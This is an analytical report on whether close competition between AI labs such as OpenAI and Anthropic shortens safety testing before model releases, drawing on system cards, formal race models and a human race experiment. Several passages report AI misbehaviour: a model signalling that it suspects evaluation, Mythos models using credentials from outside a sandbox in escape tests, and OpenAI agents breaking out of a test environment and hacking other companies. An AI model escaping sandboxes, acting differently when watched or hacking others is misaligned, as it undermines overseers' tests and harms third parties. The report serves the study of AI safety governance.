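# Release caution and competitive closeness among AI labs

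## What counts as release caution and as a close race

An AI lab here means a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Release caution means the time, testing and outside scrutiny a lab gives a model before and during its release, and the limits it sets on who can use the model and for what. The leading labs now release models of similar ability within days of one another, and the question is whether such closeness makes them less careful. No established study seems to measure the link directly, so the evidence has to come from the documents labs publish with their models, outside testers' reports, company policies, capability scores, formal models and experiments with human players.

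OpenAI was in this position at the start of September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it presented as the most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. OpenAI had not yet released its own new model, Astra, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its training had ended some time before, according to *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. If OpenAI's safety staff had wanted another month of tests, customers could have bought Fable but not Astra during that month. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), explained that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball was complaining about government restrictions on releases,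 but a delay that a lab chooses for itself has the same financial effect.

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI may have rushed, or its safety work may have had a fixed end date that happened to fall just after Anthropic's launch. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know what OpenAI did in the preceding weeks and what it would have done without a rival. Outsiders can see some of what it did, but they have to infer the rest by comparing releases made under more and less pressure.

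### The steps of a release

A model has no single completion date. During training, the lab saves checkpoints, copies of the model at successive stages, and tests several of them. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, however harmful, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The end of training is the natural point from which to count how long a lab spent on tests, but outsiders seldom learn when training ended unless an executive mentions it, as Altman did. Staff may also be using the model in their own work by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment.

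A lab's internal tests cover dangerous capabilities, the strength of the safeguards and the model's behavior. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported tests of whether the model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, how far it could speed up AI research, and how well it could attack computer systems. Such tests can lead a lab to change its product. OpenAI changed the point at which its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it found that the models were easier to "jailbreak" (trick past their safeguards) than before. The public learns of this work afterwards from the lab, which chooses how much of the testing schedule to disclose along with the results.

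Outside tests often begin while the internal ones are still running. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. In a methodology review, outsiders check the lab's tests without repeating them. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI spent several weeks taking advice on how it had estimated the worst possible misuse, changed its procedure, and gave reasons where it declined a recommendation. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score the help it gives. The public record of this work is a summary in the lab's own document and sometimes a separate report by the tester. OpenAI reviews and approves such reports about its models before publication.

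Each leading lab has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. To make its decision, the lab compares the evidence with the framework's thresholds. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's verdict on those two models, which placed both at "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and only Astra at "High" for AI self-improvement. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination on the final release candidate and on the trend across checkpoints, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third party's notes on one of the company's cards. The same notes record that Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a separate judgment about cyber risk that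 the policy did not require, so a release decision can depend on more than the framework. Labs usually publish the verdict but not the deliberation behind it. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, with some details redacted, that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is a lab's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about the earlier steps comes from these cards. The cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra are each dated the day the model was released.

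Labs open access last, and often gradually. OpenAI released Astra first to "a limited set of organizations" (*GPT-6 Astra*), then to paying users and developers over the following days. Anthropic has instead divided access by kind of user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong blocks on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, which is open to organisations that apply and pass a check. These last steps are easy to observe because customers notice at once what they can use. However, labs take most of the care in the steps before the card, which are the least publicly documented.

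### Four proxies for caution

People outside a lab can't observe its caution directly, so they have to rely on proxies. Four recur in the evidence.

Testing time is the number of days that the lab or an outside tester spends on a model before release. A given tester's testing window is the number of days it had or used. Testing time reflects a lab's willingness to wait, which is hard to fake because waiting costs money. It misleads when a day of testing achieves more in one case than in another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes an evaluation period of at least 20 business days in its scheme of access levels, but the scheme also depends on what testers can access. With minimal time and "black-box" access, which lets them do little more than send prompts and read answers, testers can give only basic assurance. A small update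 may need fewer days than a new model, and automated tests may do in a week what used to take a month.

System card timing is the interval between a model's release and the publication of its system card. It shows whether the lab had written up its safety case by the time it began selling the model, and whether users could read that case before relying on the model. But it doesn't measure how thorough the card is or how good the safety work was. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of release, 17 November, and has a change log. Once every lab publishes on release day, timing can no longer be used to distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

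A staged release begins with few users or restricted functions and widens later. It reflects a lab's willingness to give up early revenue while the lab and others learn what the model does in use. One of the policies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists staged release among its safeguards, as a way "to prepare the external ecosystem". But the choice may not be the lab's. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. The US government had asked for the limited preview, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. A shortage of computing capacity could also lead a lab to stage a release.

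Third-party access, the last of the four, is the extent to which outside organisations can test the model before release. The usual testers are METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Access shows how willing a lab is to let people it does not employ check its claims, but it does not give them power over the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Testers also may not see the final product. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR tested an early version that differed from the model Anthropic released. Legislation would not necessarily fix these problems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute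 for Security and Technology, 2026) observes that, under a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, CAISI could not block a release, and a deadline would let the lab go ahead if the tests ran late.

All four measure a lab's caution. They don't measure safety, which is how little harm the model does once people use it. A short test can be good if the testers know where the danger lies and have full access. A long test can be poor if the testers ask the wrong questions or the model recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, yet the model mentioned suspecting an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes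 that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The same release shows why results can't be used to measure effort. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by getting out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This is evidence that the new model behaves better, though its suspicions weaken that evidence somewhat, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic took more care over the release. Restrictions are also ambiguous. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, which could mean that its safeguards are laxer or, as Anthropic maintains, that they are equally robust but stop fewer harmless requests.

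### Closeness, and what it is confused with

Competitive closeness is how small the capability gap is between a lab's best model and its nearest rival's. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over it on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, put the two models level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Astra three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The race was close on all three measures, though they differ on which model, if either, was ahead.

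The closeness of a race is separate from the number of competitors. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and adds at least 10 to 12 models and variants from five American labs. Even with fifteen companies competing, one can be far ahead of the rest.

Those launch counts measure pace more than closeness. Two labs can both improve very fast while the gap between them stays the same, or both slow down while it closes. A lab that releases a model every two months has less time to test each one, whether or not a competitor is close. If races also happen to be close when releases are frequent, shorter testing times may be attributed to closeness when pace caused them.

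Of the three, rank is the hardest to separate from closeness. The gap between two labs is the same for both, but one is ahead and the other behind, and they may respond in opposite ways. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, and those who fell behind chose it more often. The finding is exploratory and the participants were not running companies, but it shows that averaging over both labs could completely hide their opposite responses.

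### Three views of what rivalry does

The first view is that close rivals cut safety work because neither can risk waiting for the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this argument, the prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground, so none does. If this view is right, a narrowing gap should lead to shorter testing, later system cards, briefer restrictions and less outside access, at both the leading lab and its rival.

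On the second view, the pressure comes from being behind. A trailing lab takes less care so it can catch up, while a lab with a secure lead can take its time. A narrowing gap should therefore affect the two labs differently. The follower's testing time and outside access should recover as it catches up, and the leader's should stay the same until it loses the lead or expects to.

The third view holds that competition can reward caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. On this view, the proxies should hold or improve as the gap narrows, first at one lab and then at those that copy it, because customers and recruits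 who see little difference in capability have more reason to choose the lab they trust most. This prediction is uncertain because Amodei also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and says that the upward pull is stronger when the careful company leads, which suggests that it weakens as the lead shrinks.

The three views can differ over a single event. On 30 November 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI had drawn roughly level, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, accepting what Amodei called "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The first view does not easily explain the pause, unless the summer's security incidents outweighed the rivalry. The second can explain it, because Anthropic was not clearly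 behind. The third can explain it only if other labs follow.

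## The case that close rivals cut safety work

Each step in the argument that rivalry makes labs careless is plausible, although Anthropic's pause in November 2026 fits poorly with it. Safety work takes time, because testers need days or weeks with a nearly finished model, and the lab has to fix any faults they find and test again. The lab that releases first gains the most, because it has the best product on the market until a rival responds. And when two labs are close, a small delay is enough to change their order. A lab that is six months ahead can spend an extra month on tests and still release five months before its rival, but a lab that is two weeks ahead would come second if it did the same. The argument therefore depends on how close the labs are, not just on whether they compete.

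Testing can be a prisoner's dilemma for rival labs. Suppose two labs earn 3 each if both test fully and 2 each if both cut their tests short. If only one cuts its tests short, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each lab then earns 1 more by cutting tests short, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both do so and earn 2 each instead of 3. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players even earn more per round than two safe ones, so the only drawback of playing unsafe is the risk of a setback for the winner.

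The prisoner's dilemma doesn't include the size of a lead, though. Its players are in identical positions, and the payoffs would be the same for labs a year apart as for labs a day apart. Studying the effect of closeness, and not just rivalry, requires a model in which one lab is ahead by a definite amount.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Economists who write about AI races still cite it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

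A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. The scale runs from e = 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to e = 1, where it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is easiest to read as the share of the prize a lab loses by coming second.

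In the case of two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader has an advantage Δ and picks a safety level s. The follower can then either concede or choose a lower safety level.

If the follower concedes, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Conceding is therefore worth s(1 − e). To undercut, the follower has to make up for its weaker capability by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so it must set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins the race and succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, and that is what undercutting is worth. The follower gains by undercutting when

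s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the top team in a field of any size, because only the runner-up threatens it. They assume the leader chooses as much safety as the ceiling allows, since a team that can win with more safety has no reason to accept less.

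Suppose a team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, so e = 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can set its safety level s no higher than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried 0.3, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer that to the 0.15 it gets by conceding (0.3 × 0.5). With a lead of 0.4, the leader can raise s to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it can be completely safe. If the teams are tied, s falls to zero, even if they mind losing only slightly.

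### The number of teams and what they know

In the model, each team draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. With n teams, the best leads the second best by μ/(n + 1) on average, which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. So when teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams add to the danger by narrowing the average lead. For any given lead, the number of teams further back makes no difference.

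Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then picks the same safety level and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds δ to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. In an intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones.

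With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when both know everything. Because the risk starts at zero in this example, more information cannot lower it. A team that knows its rival's capability can tell when the race is close, and it cuts its precautions when it is.

The ranking of information levels by danger can change. When μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know everything face a 67% chance of disaster, lower than the 78% they face if each knows only its own capability. Knowing nothing is still safest, at 50%. Extra teams can also reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field.

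Today's labs are closest to the case of full information. They can try a rival's model within hours of its release, although they can't see what the rival is keeping private.

### Who holds the view now

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Their Delphi study ran for three rounds in late 2025. Participants answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance that competition will cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses,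 at 16.6%. With pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any of the risks.

In written comments, one expert expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. This expert thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner takes all. Another thought the race would be easy to cool down, because every developer wants to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Developers could, for instance, set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another. Saeri and colleagues see a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society at large gets the benefits.

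The figures are better evidence of how worried the experts are than of any link between closeness and caution. The researchers gave them a definition that already described competition as increasing the risk that developers release unsafe systems, so an expert could hardly rate the risk without accepting the link. The definition also covered both states and companies, and it didn't mention how close the competitors were. The panel may also lean towards worry, because some members had put themselves forward and, as the researchers acknowledge, specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

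More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asks Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow the race if people are to survive. Altman said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

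These people know the pressure firsthand, but the claim is also convenient for them, since a lab that can't slow down alone has an excuse for not trying. The claim also doesn't quite match what the labs have done. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies, and Altman said the breach had forced it to pause its training. Anthropic's pause followed in November. Both labs paused without an international framework to protect them. A serious enough scare can evidently outweigh the pressure, but these pauses don't show how labs behave when nothing has just gone wrong.

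The financial stakes have also grown since 2013. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. They have to keep offering better models to justify those prices. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. To earn a profit on that investment, the labs need to outpace their competitors. In the model, this raises e, so a lab with the same lead chooses less safety.

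*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, counts race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger from AI more likely, because they push labs to deploy before testing enough. Supporters of this view can also cite the *Financial Times*' 2025 report that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests, and the marginal-risk clauses that let some labs relax their safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. They can also point to structural biology, where scientists racing to solve the same protein structure did hastier and poorer work.

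### One race or many

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race with one prize and one release. Real labs release repeatedly, so a lab that comes second with one model can come first with the next. This weakens the argument. Under the paper's formula, e is 0.1 if losing a single round costs a lab only a tenth of what it hopes to earn. A lead of 0.1 then allows complete safety, compared with a safety level of only 0.2 when e is 0.5. But there is a limit to how small e can get. If Dean Ball is right that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, coming second is expensive even when the lab can try again.

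Accidents also hurt some labs more than others. In the model a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, which is reasonable for a catastrophe but not for a data leak at one company, after which some customers would go to the rival. Suppose a leader's failure leaves the follower with 0.2 instead of 0. The follower then has more reason to wait, because conceding is worth s(1 − e) + 0.2(1 − s), and the ceiling on the leader's safety rises. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.43. With a lead of 0.4, it rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. (If the follower is left with a, the ceiling is (Δ + a)/(e + a), up to 1.) The closer race is still more dangerous, but the difference is smaller.

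The score c − s also rests on the assumption that safety always slows a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader of the paper objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world. A company won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its files, so work that prevents such faults makes the product better. The objection is weaker for tests of rare dangers that most customers never notice, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a lab could cut those tests without making its product less attractive.

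Repetition also matters because labs can respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, from a standstill to full speed. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' full speed. Once either firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

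The outcome depends on how great that risk is. Fudenberg and Koh measure it as a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, averaged over the whole race. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that both start at the threshold can't sustain mutual restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between these values, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

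Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits. It earns slightly more, 0.3448, if it races from the start, so it races. If the rival would also hold back once level, the leader does better to slow down and let it catch up. The two firms then advance side by side at the pace of their safety work. Restraint is therefore possible between firms that are exactly level, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a dead heat leads to no safety at all.

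The models also differ on the effect of information about rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back partly because its rival would notice a breach and start racing. A firm that can develop in secret for a long time before deploying can build a large lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range mutual restraint may survive only if the secret period is short. The two results are compatible because in a single race a lab can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much to gamble, while over a longer contest it can also use that knowledge to enforce restraint.

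Fudenberg and Koh don't show that labs will restrain themselves. The firms in their model hold back only if they expect that a disaster is fairly likely and would ruin them too. Even then, in the middle range, they may get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. The firms also choose only how fast to develop, not how thoroughly to test, so the model applies more directly to a pause like Anthropic's than to the length of a testing window.

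### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the view can reply to the point about accidents by saying that customers punish failures they can see and trace to a particular lab, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. Mills reports the opposing hope that civil or criminal liability will give companies a reason to make their products safe. Liability should help with ordinary harms, but one expert in the Delphi study pointed out that it gives no protection against human extinction, because nobody could hold a developer liable afterward.

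Those who think close rivals cut safety work respond to the point about repeated releases by arguing that the repetition may soon end. If AI systems take over AI research, a lab that is slightly ahead can use its better model to build the next one sooner, and its lead may grow until nobody can catch up. One of the coming rounds would then decide the contest, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but progress accelerates so much that the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A lab three months behind its rival on the same path would therefore be only halfway when the rival finished.

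In Gan's model, three competing labs go through this period at full speed. A common limit on the share of computing power each devotes to research, set at the level that is best for the labs jointly, would lengthen the period to 69 months. Gan attributes the difference to two causes. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each is more likely to win the commercial prize if it arrives earlier. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. That figure assumes the contest is removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

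These numbers can't show that labs are in such a race, because the model assumes it. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the competing labs devote half of their computing power to research. The 18-month and 75% figures, which Gan calls illustrative, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the labs choose the assumed research share. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it covers speed but not a decision to shorten tests.

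Gan's result on open research complicates the claim that closeness itself is the danger. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would stay level, yet they would slow to the pace of coordinated labs because none could get ahead. Real open releases fall short of this, since they come late and labs keep some research private. But the result suggests that a close race is dangerous when one lab can still break away and win for good, because labs that expect to stay level have less reason to hurry.

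If the defenders are right, one careful lab can't do much by itself. When a single lab in Gan's model slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. More safety research doesn't make up the difference if labs keep racing at full speed. In the model, if every lab devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common speed limit. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

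## The case that falling behind matters more than being close

The second view is that the trailing lab poses most of the danger, because it stays second if it tests carefully and has a chance of coming first only if it hurries. The leader has less reason to hurry, since it already has first place and could lose it through an accident. Closeness alone should push both labs to cut their tests, because they face the same gap.

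Suppose first place is worth 10 to a lab, second place is worth 4, and a lab that has a serious accident gets nothing. Skipping tests gives either lab a 70% chance of first place and a 30% chance of an accident, so it is worth 7 on average. The runner-up therefore gains 3 by skipping tests, while a leader that expects to stay first loses 3, however small the gap is. The gap matters only if it changes what the leader expects. If the leader thought it had just an even chance of staying first while being careful, testing would also be worth 7 (half of 10 plus half of 4), and it would have no reason to prefer testing. The view therefore holds only if leaders feel fairly secure even when their lead is small.

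### The race experiment

The most direct evidence is the 2026 race experiment with paired participants. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

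A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player therefore earned 1.4 units more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the competitor did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

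Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average, and the danger of a setback did little to deter them. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. Both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, at 64%, but the researchers added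 that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age and sex.

The competitor's last move had a much clearer effect. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a competitor's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0 (calculated, like the other intervals here, from the published coefficients and standard errors). A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Some pairs played more riskily throughout, so part of this effect may not be imitation. In a second analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio for a player who is level and has just played Safe is 1.3, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.8,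 compared with 1.9 in the equivalent analysis without those baselines.

The evidence that players took more risks when behind is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. In their fullest regression, each step of lead cuts the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26%, but the interval runs from under 1% to 44%, and the estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, which happened more often than not, the regression estimates that a lead raises those odds. A simpler regression, which assumes that a lead has the same effect in every situation, links a lead with slightly more Unsafe play, but the link is not statistically significant.

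The analysis with a baseline for each pair shows the same reversal. Its coefficients imply that after both players chose Safe, a player in a typical pair would choose Unsafe 69% of the time when one step behind, 62% when level and 55% when one step ahead. After both chose Unsafe, the figures are 54%, 61% and 68%. None of the coefficients for position in this analysis is significant at the 5% level.

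Falling behind may still lead players to gamble, even if these numbers don't show it. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those who habitually chose it tended to lead, which makes leaders look reckless. The researchers warn against reading the associations as causal. An experiment that randomly gave one player in each pair a head start would separate the effect of position from the habits that produce it.

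The rule that only winners can suffer a setback may also explain any effect of position. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units without risk. In a nine-round race where the chance of a setback could reach 60%, one more Unsafe choice by a secure leader raised that chance by 6.7 percentage points and lowered the expected prize by 6.7 units. A player who cared only about the payout would therefore choose Unsafe when far behind and avoid it when securely ahead, even without any fear of losing. This incentive would be weaker in the AI industry, where a lab's own accident can ruin it even if it comes second.

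The researchers also built a simplified evolutionary model, in which players in a population of 100 tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Each player uses one of four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the competitor's last move, or open with Unsafe and then copy the competitor's last move. When the maximum risk is below 20%, players who always choose Unsafe take over. Between 20% and 60%, copiers who open with Unsafe do best, and above 60%, copiers who open with Safe do best.

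Unconditional safety never lasts in this model, because a competitor who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead at almost no risk. At a 90% maximum, the copier who opens with Safe does well partly because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe competitor, loses, and so never faces the setback. The model gives a reason why unsafe play spreads from one competitor to another, but it can't show that laggards take more risks, since none of the four strategies responds to position in the race. The researchers treat the copying strategies as rough substitutes for a strategy that does.

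### From a £2 prize to a company

The finding about imitation probably applies to AI labs better than the one about position. It agrees with earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy their partner's last move, so it doesn't depend on the details of this game. But participants saw their competitor's choice as soon as the round ended, whereas a lab learns how long its rival tested a model only when the rival publishes something, and sometimes not even then. It would have to respond to rumours and launch dates instead.

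The amounts of money are harder to scale up. A setback cost a participant a couple of pounds from a 20-minute task, and people may gamble with £2 in ways they wouldn't with a company. Behaviour barely changed between a 60% and a 90% maximum, so the experiment gives little basis for predicting how a board would respond to a larger danger. Participants also decided alone, within two minutes, and never met their competitor again. At a lab, staff whose job is to raise objections review the decision, and customers and regulators remember the result.

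Second place was worth almost nothing in the game because the prize was much larger than the earnings from individual rounds. A lab with the second-best model still has paying customers, which should make it less desperate. But participants had no investors to answer to and no large debts, either of which could make a lab more desperate. The size of the effects in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to companies, and even the direction of the effect of position needs support from other evidence.

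### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives clearer conditions, using a formal model of two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which carries a lower risk of disaster. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

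A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, e measures enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consider a laggard at level 1 whose rival is at level 2. Let p be the chance that a deployment by the laggard ends the race, in victory or disaster, and let d be the part of p that is disaster. If the laggard waits, it expects to lose some amount L. If it deploys, it loses 1 with probability d, loses nothing if it wins, and with probability 1 − p is back where it started, still expecting to lose L. Gambling is better when

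d + (1 − p)L < L, which simplifies to pL > d.

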